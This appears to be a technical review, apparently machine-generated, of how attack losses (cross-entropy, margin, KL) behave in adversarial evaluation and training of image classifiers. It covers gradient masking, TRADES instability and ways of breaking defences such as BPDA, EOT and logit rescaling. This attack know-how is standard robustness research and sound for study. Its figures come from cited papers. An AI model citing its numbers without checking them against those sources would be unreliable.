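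Because the tenth class lies below the third and fourth, this ratio is greater than 1, and lowering $z_y$ increases it. Raising the third and fourth logits also increases it. The extra steps therefore lower the true class's logit and raise the logits of two wrong classes that an ordinary margin attack would ignore.

All of these attacks spread their early steps over several wrong classes and concentrate on one near the end. MIFPE and the probability margin shift gradually, while the sequential attacks switch all at once. The most natural explanation for the order effect is that the attacker doesn't know early on which class it can reach, so a gradient that includes several classes is more useful. Close to the boundary, the choice is largely made, and weight on the other classes only slows the attack down. No experiment has separated this explanation from the benefit of simply changing direction.

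Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) follow the same pattern in *SDM*, a newer attack. They blame an unsuitable objective for "high-loss non-adversarial examples", inputs that the model still classifies correctly despite a high loss. The first stage of their attack maximises $-p_y$, which is again equivalent to cross-entropy under a sign step, and later stages use a ratio built from differences between probabilities. They report that SDM is stronger and more efficient than previous attacks.

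*MOS-Attack* (2025) combines losses at the same time instead of in sequence. It optimises a small set of adversarial examples together against up to eight surrogate losses, so no single example has to score well on all of them. A version with only three of the eight losses, chosen because they complement one another, also performed well.

How much the choice of loss matters depends on which other attacks the evaluator runs. When Al-Najjar and Jelasity combined each untargeted attack with targeted DLR, changing the untargeted loss changed the final robust accuracy by at most 0.12 points on any model.

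### The missing test of KL

Croce and Hein, Yu and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Antoniou and colleagues all test the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses, but none of them tests KL. There seems to be no published head-to-head test of KL as an evaluation attack. Recent work still uses KL to generate training inputs. For instance, one defence in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) runs PGD on the KL divergence between predictions on perturbed and clean inputs, but only during training.

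The most similar attack with published results is GAMA-PGD (Sriramanan et al., 2020). Its loss is the margin loss plus the squared distance between the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed images. Like KL, the distance term uses no label and has zero gradient at the clean image. Its weight starts at 50 times that of the margin and falls to zero over the first quarter of the run, so the early steps mostly move the output away from its clean value in whatever direction is easiest.

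In tests by Yu and colleagues, GAMA-PGD lowered robust accuracy more than the plain margin loss on 14 of 15 CIFAR-10 models under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, typically by 0.3 to 2 percentage points. On the fifteenth, a network by Atzmon and colleagues, robust accuracy was 79.69% under GAMA-PGD and 40.07% under the margin loss. GAMA-PGD probably did worse there because the program computed both terms of its loss from softmax probabilities, which can underflow, rather than from logits, which do not.

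That is encouraging for starting an attack with a label-free loss, but it is weak evidence for KL itself. Antoniou and colleagues ran their sequence of three ordinary losses with GAMA-PGD's step sizes and did at least as well as GAMA-PGD on 13 of 15 models. The squared distance may help only because it changes the loss early in the run. An attack that used KL to the end would also keep the fault described earlier, that on an uncertain prediction it can reach a high loss by making the model more confident in the right answer.

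## What happens when the loss is used to train a model?

When the network is already trained, the better loss is the one that finds more adversarial examples. Training is different because the network changes after every attack, and some of those changes make the attack fail without making the network robust.

In an extreme case, Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against the one-step fast gradient sign attack. At the end of training, the network correctly classified 94.22% of images perturbed by that attack but only 75.43% of clean images. Under 40 steps of PGD, its accuracy was 1.62%. The one-step attack had come to raise accuracy, even though almost every image still had an adversarial example nearby.

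Adversarial training aims to minimise the worst loss within the budget. What it minimises in practice is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\, A_\theta(x),\, y)\big],$$

where $A_\theta(x)$ is the image at which the attack stops. This quantity can fall because no perturbation within the budget does much harm any more. It can also fall because the gradients have become less useful, so that the attack stops at a harmless image and misses a harmful one. The training loss is the same in both cases.

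Training programs usually hold the perturbed image constant when they update the network, so no update is calculated to steer the attack away from adversarial examples. But each update lowers the loss at the image the attack found and does nothing about images the attack never reaches. Over thousands of updates, this could leave a low loss along the attack's usual paths and adversarial examples elsewhere. A loss that works well for PGD on a fixed network may therefore be a poor choice for training, if the network can easily change so that PGD misses the adversarial examples that remain.

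### Three inner losses and two outer objectives

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, separated the loss that the training attack maximises (the inner loss) from the objective that the network then minimises (the outer objective). The inner loss was cross-entropy, KL or the margin. The outer objective was either cross-entropy on the perturbed image, as in standard adversarial training, or the TRADES objective, which adds a KL term to cross-entropy on the clean image.

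All the networks were WRN-28-10s, and the training attack took 10 steps of 2/255 within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The weaker test attack was 40 steps of PGD on the margin loss. The stronger one combined Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and on DLR with an attack that targets each wrong class in turn. These are the accuracies (%) on CIFAR-10, with the difference between the two attacks in the last column:

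| Outer objective | Inner loss | Clean | Weaker attack | Stronger attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cross-entropy | 84.85 | 53.87 | 50.80 | 3.07 |
| Standard | KL | 88.21 | 50.67 | 48.53 | 2.14 |
| Standard | Margin | 85.12 | 54.72 | 48.79 | 5.93 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01 | 54.19 | 52.76 | 1.43 |
| TRADES | KL | 82.74 | 53.85 | 51.91 | 1.94 |
| TRADES | Margin | 81.60 | 54.47 | 51.28 | 3.19 |

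They repeated the experiment with 500,000 extra images, which a separate classifier had labelled:

| Outer objective | Inner loss | Clean | Weaker attack | Stronger attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cross-entropy | 90.93 | 61.46 | 58.41 | 3.05 |
| Standard | KL | 91.86 | 59.49 | 56.89 | 2.60 |
| Standard | Margin | 90.01 | 61.53 | 55.18 | 6.35 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 89.12 | 61.25 | 58.98 | 2.27 |
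| TRADES | KL | 88.36 | 61.11 | 59.45 | 1.66 |
| TRADES | Margin | 86.88 | 61.37 | 57.82 | 3.55 |

Standard training with the margin loss gives the highest accuracy under the weaker attack in both tables. Under the stronger attack, it ranks second-worst in the first table and worst in the second. Gowal and colleagues take the large drop in accuracy as a sign of gradient masking. Some gap is normal, since a stronger attack finds a few more adversarial examples on almost any network, but the gap for the margin loss is about twice that for cross-entropy. The weaker attack was also likely to miss adversarial examples on these networks, because it maximised the same loss that they had trained against.

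With the outer objective unchanged, replacing cross-entropy with the margin as the inner loss lowered robust accuracy. The drops were 2.0 and 3.2 points under standard training, and smaller under TRADES, at 1.5 and 1.2 points.

In all six pairs of rows with the same inner loss, changing the outer objective from standard training to TRADES raised accuracy under the stronger attack, by 0.6 to 3.4 points, and narrowed the gap. It also lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 to 5.5 points. Part of the gain in robust accuracy doesn't depend on TRADES. When Gowal and colleagues ran standard training with a 20% larger budget, robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 51.81%, almost level with the 51.91% of ordinary TRADES. With the extra images, the larger budget closed about a third of the difference between standard training and TRADES.

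Standard training with KL as the inner loss gave the highest clean accuracy but low robust accuracy, as one would expect from a weak training attack. A KL attack can move an image away from the decision boundary, as explained earlier, and standard training then uses an image that is easier to classify than the original. The same image is still useful under TRADES, because the outer KL term penalises a change of prediction in either direction.

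The evidence is too thin to say whether cross-entropy or KL works better inside TRADES. Cross-entropy was ahead by 0.85 points with CIFAR-10 alone, and KL was ahead by 0.47 points with the extra images. Ten repeats of the standard recipe varied by about a quarter of a point, so the second difference could easily be chance.

An experiment by Dong and colleagues suggests why the TRADES objective is steadier. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. TRADES still reached nearly 100% accuracy on clean and perturbed training images, while standard adversarial training failed to converge. A small change in the parameters can send the attack to a very different perturbation, which makes the training gradient jump. Dong and colleagues prove that between two nearby sets of parameters, the gradient of the adversarial loss can change by up to $2\varepsilon K$ more than the gradient of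 the clean loss, where $K$ bounds how fast the parameter gradient varies with the image. The clean cross-entropy term in TRADES does not have these jumps. Standard adversarial training also converged on random labels when they started with the clean loss and gradually shifted to the adversarial loss. The experiment measured convergence, so it is only indirect evidence about masking.

### Training on the margin, class by class

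Gowal and colleagues' result does not rule out every kind of margin training. The ordinary margin attack pushes up only the runner-up class. Training could therefore produce a network in which one wrong class's score rises quickly at first, then levels off below the true class's, so the attack uses up its budget on a class that never overtakes the true one. This mechanism is a guess, but it predicts that attacking each wrong class separately should be less prone to this failure.

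The BETA attack described earlier also has a training version. Robey and colleagues use BETA to find a perturbation for each training image, then train the model to minimise cross-entropy on the perturbed image. They argue that the attack should use the margin and training should use cross-entropy, for the reasons given earlier.

They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using both the checkpoint that did best on a validation set and the last checkpoint. They trained each network against a 10-step attack. MART is a variant of adversarial training that treats correctly and wrongly classified images differently. The table gives robust accuracy (%).

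| Training method | PGD-40, best | PGD-40, last | BETA, best | BETA, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.91 | 39.45 | 43.64 | 40.21 |
| TRADES | 47.76 | 42.92 | 44.31 | 40.97 |
| MART | 48.41 | 41.55 | 44.81 | 41.22 |
| BETA training | 45.22 | 45.00 | 44.54 | 44.36 |

At the best checkpoint, the four methods' accuracies under BETA are within about a point of each other. By the last checkpoint, the BETA-trained network had lost almost nothing, while the others had lost three to seven points to robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images falls while the training loss keeps improving. The BETA-trained network also shows little sign of masking, since its accuracy is slightly lower under BETA, the attack it trained against, than under PGD.

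These results would be more convincing with a full AutoAttack evaluation. Robey and colleagues ran Auto-PGD, but its results look unreliable because Auto-PGD is normally stronger than plain 40-step PGD, yet it left accuracy three points higher, at 42.62%, on the last checkpoint of standard training. BETA training also takes a lot of compute, because every wrong class needs its own attack.

Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the use of a surrogate in the attack. Dong and colleagues attribute it to the labels, arguing that some images lie so close to a class boundary that their perturbed versions shouldn't be labelled with 100% confidence, and that the network memorises these labels. BETA training keeps the hard labels and still avoids overfitting in this experiment, which seems to count against Dong and colleagues' explanation. But a network trained on stronger and more varied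 attacks may take longer to memorise the labels.

### Maximising the distance to the boundary

In MMA (max-margin adversarial) training, "margin" means something else: the distance $d_\theta(x,y)$ from an image to the nearest input that the network misclassifies. Ding and colleagues start from the objective

$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{correct}} \max\{0,\ d_{\max}-d_\theta(x,y)\} \;+\; \beta\sum_{\text{wrong}} \mathrm{CE}(x,y).$$

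It pushes the boundary away from each correctly classified image until the distance reaches $d_{\max}$, and trains normally on the rest.

Ding and colleagues' motivation is that no single budget suits every image. If the boundary is 3/255 away from an image and the training budget is 8/255, standard training lowers the loss at a point well past the boundary. This may not move the boundary outwards and could even bring it closer. Lowering the loss exactly at the boundary moves the boundary outwards. They prove that, for smooth functions, the gradient of the distance to the boundary with respect to the parameters is a multiple of the gradient of the logit margin at the nearest adversarial example.

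The method approximates that example by running PGD with a budget stored for each image, then searching along the resulting direction for the point where the smoothed margin crosses zero. The network trains on that point with cross-entropy, whose gradient has the same direction as the smoothed margin's.

Even with the smoothed loss, training made the loss very flat around the images. This made it harder for PGD to find the boundary, so training continued with poor estimates of the distance to it. To counter this, Ding and colleagues added cross-entropy on clean images, with a weight of one third. The added term lowers the loss at the clean image and makes the loss surface around it steeper.

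Later evaluations suggest the repair was only partial. In the results of Yu and colleagues given above, PGD overestimated an MMA network's robust accuracy by eight or nine points compared with AutoAttack. Ding and colleagues had tested each CIFAR-10 network in their $\ell_\infty$ comparison with 320 PGD attacks per image, 10 on the network itself and 310 transferred from other networks. Repeating PGD is a poor substitute for a separate attack on each class, which these tests lacked.

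### Logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty related to the KL term in TRADES, which makes the logits of a clean image and its adversarial version similar. They reported that this penalty raised accuracy on ImageNet under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed two penalties that take less compute because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of pairs of clean images similar, and logit squeezing keeps the logits small.

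Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested all three in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). On MNIST, they first ran PGD with the usual 40 small steps, then with 200 steps about 20 times as large from one random start, and finally with the same 200 steps from 10,000 random starts. The table shows robust accuracy (%) on 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 0.3.

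| Training method | 40 small steps | 200 large steps | 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| Adversarial logit pairing, clean training images | 96.0 | 93.8 | 88.9 |
| Standard adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Standard adversarial training with logit pairing | 96.6 | 93.8 | 85.7 |

Plots of the loss around an image showed many local maxima, so attacks from most starting points failed. This kind of masking has little to do with vanishing logit gradients, and rescaling the logits would not fix it.

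The penalties that take little compute thus gave almost no robustness, whereas adversarial logit pairing gave about as much as adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual size, adversarial logit pairing without further adversarial training kept 10.7% accuracy, compared with 6.7% for standard adversarial training. Accuracy with logit squeezing fell from 27.0% to 1.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, the accuracy of a network released by Kannan and colleagues fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach and colleagues also cite an earlier attack by Engstrom and colleagues that reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet network trained with adversarial logit pairing to 0.6%.

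The evidence against adversarial logit pairing is therefore that its benefit was much smaller than first reported and sometimes vanished. TRADES is closer to adversarial logit pairing than to the penalties that need little computation, because it penalises disagreement between the model's outputs on a clean image and an attacked one. For small perturbations, its KL term is also approximately a weighted variance of the logit changes, as shown earlier. One difference is that the TRADES attack maximises the same disagreement that training then reduces.

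### Overestimated robustness in TRADES

Li and colleagues suspected that TRADES might share the fault, and trained the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with different random seeds. The weight $\beta$ on the KL term was 3, the batch size 256 and the learning rate 0.1. Two of the resulting networks compare as follows (accuracy in %):

| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
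| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

The unstable network does better on clean accuracy and against PGD, but it is about half as robust as the other network against AutoAttack. Square Attack caused most of the drop in accuracy, although it uses no gradients and should normally be weaker than PGD.

Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD exceeded that under Square Attack by at least eight points. Out of ten seeds for each setting, at a learning rate of 0.1, these many runs were unstable:

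| Batch size | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 256 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 512 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With a batch size of 128 and $\beta = 3$, cutting the learning rate to 0.01 made all ten runs stable. Stability also depends on the dataset. With a batch size of 256 and $\beta = 1$, one of six runs on CIFAR-10 was unstable, compared with all ten on CIFAR-100 and two of three on Tiny ImageNet.

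These frequencies overstate the risk in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues kept the learning rate constant in their main experiments to isolate the effect. When they lowered it at epochs 100 and 150, as most training recipes do in some form, all three CIFAR-100 runs with $\beta = 3$ were stable. With $\beta = 1$, all three runs were still badly unstable, with average accuracy of 28.80% under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack.

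The accuracy under PGD barely moves when a run becomes unstable, so it is useless as a warning. Li and colleagues tracked two other quantities. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) estimates how much further the loss could still rise from the attack's final image $x^k$. If $g$ is the gradient there, then for an $\ell_\infty$ budget

$$\mathrm{FOSC} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\langle x+\delta-x^k,\ g\rangle = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle x^k-x,\ g\rangle.$$

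For two pixels with gradient (0.5, −0.2) and a budget of 1, FOSC is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 if the attack has moved them by (1, −1), and no small move within the budget would help. If the attack has moved them by (1, 1), FOSC is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the attack stopped too early. The second quantity is the average cosine similarity between the gradient signs at different steps of the attack. It is close to 1 when the attack keeps going in one direction and low when the loss surface is rugged. In unstable runs, FOSC jumped and the similarity dropped in the same epoch. However, FOSC would not detect a network with underflowing logits, because the gradient is zero and that makes FOSC zero too.

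Li and colleagues think the network overfits to the KL attack. Without using the label, the attack pushes the clean and perturbed predictions apart and training pulls them together, until the attack can no longer produce large differences. In the epoch when one run became unstable, they found that the parameter gradient of the KL term spiked on several batches, while that of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. The direction of the total gradient changed abruptly at the same points.

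This ties the instability to the KL term, but in their own results the instability disappeared as $\beta$ rose from 1 to 6. If the KL term were the cause, giving it more weight should have made the instability worse. Perhaps a heavily weighted KL term keeps the predictions smooth, while a lightly weighted one lets the surface that the attack has to search around each image become rugged. Training with cross-entropy in the inner attack and the KL term in the outer loss, as Gowal and colleagues did, would show whether the inner loss is responsible.

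Some runs recovered on their own. In one of them, clean training accuracy dipped and FOSC fell almost to zero in the same epoch, possibly because an unusually difficult batch caused a large update that moved the network out of a bad region. The proposed fix imitates this. If FOSC on the validation set exceeds a threshold, the program adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. It also does not save any checkpoint whose FOSC is too high.

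On the previously unstable seeds, the repair raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99%, close to the 20.09% of regular runs. Not saving masked checkpoints probably accounts for some of the gain, but the averages don't separate its effect from that of the noise. For most users, it is simpler to choose $\beta = 6$, which many papers already use, and to check the finished network with Square Attack.

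### TRADES networks that hold up

Many TRADES networks pass that check. Gowal and colleagues used TRADES for their final models, together with larger networks, a smoother activation function and an average of the parameters over training. For nine of these models, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they report accuracies under 40-step PGD and AutoAttack that differ by at most 2.1 points. Their largest CIFAR-10 network trained without extra images scored 58.22% under PGD and 57.20% under AutoAttack. On SVHN, accuracy fell by 3.1 and 3.3 points for two TRADES networks when they replaced PGD with their own combination of strong attacks, compared with 7.7 points for a network they trained in the standard way.

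MART did worse in the same study. A large MART network trained with extra images kept 71.08% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but only 60.63% under the stronger attacks. So the outer objective can contribute to masking as well as reduce it.

The public leaderboard RobustBench offers a tougher test because it also records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has reached on each listed network. Its top CIFAR-100 entry, a 2023 network that Wang and colleagues trained with the TRADES loss, has 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack and 42.66% under the best recorded attack. The second entry adds an operator to that network after training, which raises its accuracy under AutoAttack to 44.78%. An attack that replaces the operator's gradient with an approximation lowers this to 42.25%, so the apparent gain came from gradient masking.

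The results of Li and colleagues describe a risk in certain settings, mainly when $\beta$ is small and there are many classes, so they are not a reason to distrust every TRADES network.

### Soft labels at a low temperature

Defensive distillation masked its gradients by inflating the logits. In *LTD*, Chen and Lee (2021) tried to keep the soft labels without inflating the logits. Their method, low-temperature distillation, raises the temperature only for the teacher, an ordinary network that produces the soft labels. The student uses the same temperature in training and testing, so its logits keep their normal scale. It trains with the TRADES objective, with the soft label replacing the one-hot label in the clean term.

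In Chen and Lee's comparison, a WRN-34-10 network trained on CIFAR-10 with plain TRADES had a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 53.08% under AutoAttack.

| Teacher temperature | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.51 | 54.38 |
| 5 | 86.20 | 55.09 |
| 10 | 84.72 | 53.56 |
| 12 | 77.45 | 43.85 |
| 15 | 94.72 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 94.39 | 0.00 |

The best temperature improved on TRADES by two points, but temperature 1 already gave 1.3 of those points. At that temperature, the teacher's labels are nearly one-hot, according to Chen and Lee's description of CIFAR-10 models, so something other than soft labels must explain most of the gain. One possible explanation is the inner loss, because Chen and Lee's training attack uses the true label, whereas the original TRADES attack maximises KL. They cite Gowal and colleagues' finding that TRADES can do better when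 its inner attack uses cross-entropy.

The last two rows show a network defeating its training attack without becoming robust. At temperatures of 15 and above, accuracy against the training attack was almost 100% and clean accuracy was as high as an ordinary network's, but AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to zero. Chen and Lee attribute this to the probability that very soft labels give to irrelevant classes. Even if this explanation is wrong, keeping the student's temperature fixed prevents only one kind of masking, and their claim that it rules out the problem holds only for a suitable teacher.

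With a suitable teacher, the gains do hold under AutoAttack. Combined with adversarial weight perturbation, which also perturbs the network's parameters during training, the method raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 28.86% to 31.13%. On ImageNet, it reached 42.08% with a WRN-50-2, compared with 38.14% for the best earlier WRN-50-2.

### What leading models use

The strongest training methods still use the TRADES loss. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the method of Wang and colleagues as the state of the art and names three later projects, from 2024 and 2025, that follow it. Wang and colleagues train on up to 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, using the TRADES loss and an attack that takes 10 steps of size 2/255. Zhang and colleagues originally defined TRADES with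 KL as both the inner loss and the outer penalty, but an implementation can use a cross-entropy attack instead and still be called TRADES.

Most recent progress has come from methods that keep the existing loss. Huang and colleagues, for example, add a term that aligns the classifier's internal features with those of a diffusion model. The decoupled KL loss of Cui and colleagues, described earlier, is an exception.

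Some new methods combine all three losses. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting*, a defence for models that match images with text, minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}(z',y) + \lambda_1\big[\max_{c\ne y} z'_c - z'_y + \gamma\big]_+ + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p'\big),$$

where $z'$ and $p'$ are the logits and prediction on the attacked image, $p$ is the clean prediction, and the bracket counts only when it is positive. The middle term asks the true class to lead by at least $\gamma$. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) argues that the method does not mask gradients because the whole path from image to loss is differentiable and free of randomness. That argument is too weak. The logit-squeezing networks that Mosbach and colleagues broke were differentiable as well, and their gradients were correct at every point but led the attack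 to poor local maxima.

Networks trained by reinforcement learning may also look more robust than they are. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that they have smaller input gradients than networks trained on labels in the usual way, and that the direction of the gradient is much less stable during a PGD attack. Smaller gradients should not affect an attack that normalises its steps. Unstable directions do affect it, but Li and colleagues also found them in TRADES networks that were less robust than they seemed.

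AI systems have begun to design inner losses too. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that asks AI agents to improve machine-learning methods, GPT-5.4 wrote an adversarial training method whose attack maximises cross-entropy plus a multiple of the margin. The network then trains on a target between the one-hot label and its own prediction on the clean image, with more weight on images that have a low margin or low confidence. GPT-5.4 was the only agent to consider the logit margin explicitly. Given what happened when Gowal and colleagues used the margin in training, a design like this needs to be tested with targeted attacks and Square Attack before high accuracy under PGD counts as evidence of robustness.

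## How can a failing gradient be told from a robust model?

High robust accuracy can mean that the model resists attack or that the gradient failed to guide the attack to adversarial examples that exist. To tell which, an evaluator has to examine how the attack ran, or change something that doesn't affect the model's decisions and check whether robust accuracy changes.

### A distilled network under two losses

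*Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, attacks an MNIST network trained with defensive distillation, which leaves the network with very large logits. The attack uses three images that the network classifies correctly. PGD on cross-entropy takes 200 steps of 0.005 from each clean image, within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, and robust accuracy stays at 1.00.

The tutorial considers two explanations for the attack's failure, a step size that is too small and a gradient of zero, and plots the loss and the gradient's length at every step. If PGD takes sign steps, the step size can't be too small, because 200 steps of 0.005 could move a pixel by 1.0, over three times the budget. The tutorial attributes the failure to the saturated softmax. It then runs the same attack on the difference between logits, and robust accuracy falls to 0.00.

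The tutorial also uses the original cross-entropy attack on the teacher, the network that supplied the soft labels. The resulting images fool the distilled network too, so its accuracy is again 0.00. This proves that the robustness was false but doesn't locate the fault. Changing the loss shows that the fault was in the loss, because the path from pixels to logits stayed the same and so must already have been usable. Three images are enough for this purpose, though far too few to estimate robust accuracy.

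### Counting zeros and recording the loss

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned checks of this kind into six indicators that a program can compute:

| Sign of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The input gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it | Approximate the derivative of the faulty component |
| Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the gradient over many samples |
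| The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later, harmless image | Return the best image of the run |
| The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more or larger steps |
| The image fools a simplified copy of the model but not the model itself | Attack every component of the defence |
| The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

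Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated seven defences whose original evaluations were flawed. Each original evaluation triggered at least one indicator, and the remedies cut robust accuracy from 32–95% to at most 9%. Two sound evaluations triggered no indicators. Most of the seven defences had already been broken by others, so the experiment shows that the indicators detect known mistakes but doesn't measure how often they would detect new ones.

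Counting zeros in the input gradient detects complete underflow but misses the milder case in which only the true-class term rounds to zero, which happens at logit gaps between about 17 and 103. The evaluator should therefore also check the logits. Schwinn and colleagues identified four of their 19 models with unusual logits, confidence or gradient geometry. PGD with cross-entropy overestimated robustness by more than seven points on each of the four and was considerably more accurate on the other 15.

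Pintor and colleagues measured how much the loss still improved in the last ten steps of an attack, and found zero to five decimal places both for an adversarially trained network, where the attack had converged, and for a distilled one, where it had never moved. A flat loss curve is therefore ambiguous. Recording the gradient distinguishes the two cases, because an attack that stops at the edge of the budget usually still has a nonzero gradient pointing outwards.

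A rising loss curve can also be misleading. If a KL attack starts at a point where the model is more confident in the right answer than it was on the clean input, the loss increases steadily as that confidence grows. The margin is therefore worth recording at every step, whatever loss the attack maximises.

### A second loss or a different scale

If a second loss lowers robust accuracy, the lower figure is closer to the truth. If it doesn't, the two losses may share a fault, as cross-entropy and the margin loss do on models with imbalanced gradients, or the second loss may be weaker. Pintor and colleagues attacked a defence that adds a rejection class for suspicious inputs, and Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy to 2% with cross-entropy but only to 20% with DLR. The model's scores were often nearly equal, which made DLR's denominator extremely small. An evaluator should therefore count an image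 as robust only if both attacks fail on it.

Dividing the logits by a constant is a cleaner test because it leaves every predicted class unchanged. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) tried three divisors on a small CIFAR-10 network and compared the results with those of a cross-entropy attack targeted at the runner-up class. The table shows accuracy (%) under attack.

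| Attack | Original logits | Divided by 10 | Divided by 50 | Divided by 100 | Runner-up as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 14.04 | 3.51 | 4.40 | 4.51 | 3.08 |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ budget 1.0 | 3.82 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

Larger divisors were slightly worse, probably because they spread the upward weight almost evenly over all the wrong classes. So it makes sense to try several divisors, including some below 1 for models with very small logits.

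If rescaling the logits lowers accuracy, the original attack was too weak. Rounding was not necessarily the cause, since rescaling also changes the weights on the wrong classes. Repeating the attack in 64-bit arithmetic with the original logits would help separate the two explanations, because the extra precision reduces rounding error without changing the intended weights.

### Three superficial causes in ordinary networks

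Lee and Chandrakasan's main finding is that attacks can fail for superficial reasons on networks without any special defence. They name three causes.

Cross-entropy can be so close to zero that its gradient becomes inaccurate. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the top two logits were on average 7.20 apart on images where a one-step attack succeeded and 18.73 apart where it failed. A gap of 18.73 is just past the point where the true-class term rounds to zero. The usual remedy is to target the class with the second-highest logit.

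The second cause is that some common network components are not smooth. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, so a gradient computed while the unit is off doesn't account for what happens if the perturbation switches it on. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, has a similar problem. In a one-step attack with a budget of 8/255, 7.73% of the ReLU units and 20.60% of the max-pooling units switched. Lee and Chandrakasan substitute smooth functions when they compute the gradient, but keep the original network for the predictions.

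Finally, PGD needs more steps against some networks. A network trained with increasingly strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, kept 7.11% accuracy after five steps of PGD, compared with 0.12% for a network without the penalty. After 100 steps, the weight-decay network's accuracy was below 0.1%. Starting PGD in a direction of high curvature, found by power iteration as in virtual adversarial training, cut the 7.11% to 4.82% with the same number of gradient computations.

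Near-zero loss mattered most for PGD in several tests. On a CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation, targeting the runner-up class reduced accuracy from 6.26% to 0.10%, while smoothing the kinks reduced it only to 6.11%. The remedies lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy by less than one point, from 65.58% to 64.82%.

These errors can change the conclusion of an experiment. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, a network 16 times as wide as another appeared to be 10.14 points more robust. After Lee and Chandrakasan corrected for near-zero loss and kinks, the difference was 0.41 points.

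### Gradients broken inside the network

Changing the loss helps only if the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the pixels is usable, because the pixel gradient of every loss is a weighted sum of that Jacobian's rows. If the program computes the Jacobian as zero, the pixel gradient is zero for every loss. If the Jacobian is nonzero but wrong, changing the loss only changes the weights on the same wrong rows.

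Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defence can make gradients fail. Non-differentiable operations or numerical instability cause shattered gradients, which are missing or incorrect. Stochastic gradients vary with random choices the defence makes at test time. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as an optimisation loop that the defence runs on each image before classifying it. Softmax underflow is a form of numerical instability, so some shattered gradients can be repaired by changing the loss, but only those that break after the logits.

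Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that had been presented at a 2018 machine-learning conference as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partially.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the code unchanged, so the derivative is zero. Athalye and colleagues used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which computes the prediction with the real encoding and the gradient with a smooth function in its place. The attack reduced the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this encoding from 80% to 30%, which is lower than the robust accuracy of adversarial training alone.

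Against randomised defences, attackers average the gradient over several random draws at each step, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). One defence randomly switched off units in the network. Averaging ten gradients per step and fixing a numerical instability reduced its accuracy to 0%.

In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) attacked four successive versions of Sabre, a defence that processes the image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The third version rounded its inputs to eight levels, a non-differentiable step that made the gradient exactly zero, and the defence appeared to keep 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Carlini removed the rounding during the attack and restored it for the final test, accuracy fell to 0%.

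The second version of Sabre used a supposedly differentiable form of rounding, but its slope was negative almost everywhere, so the gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. Counting zeros in the gradient would not detect this. On the fourth version, PGD raised accuracy to 100%, while reversing every step, which amounts to minimising the loss, cut it to 4%. Reversal can help when the gradient consistently points backwards. Switching between the cross-entropy, margin and KL losses would probably not have helped, since all three would pass through the same faulty gradient.

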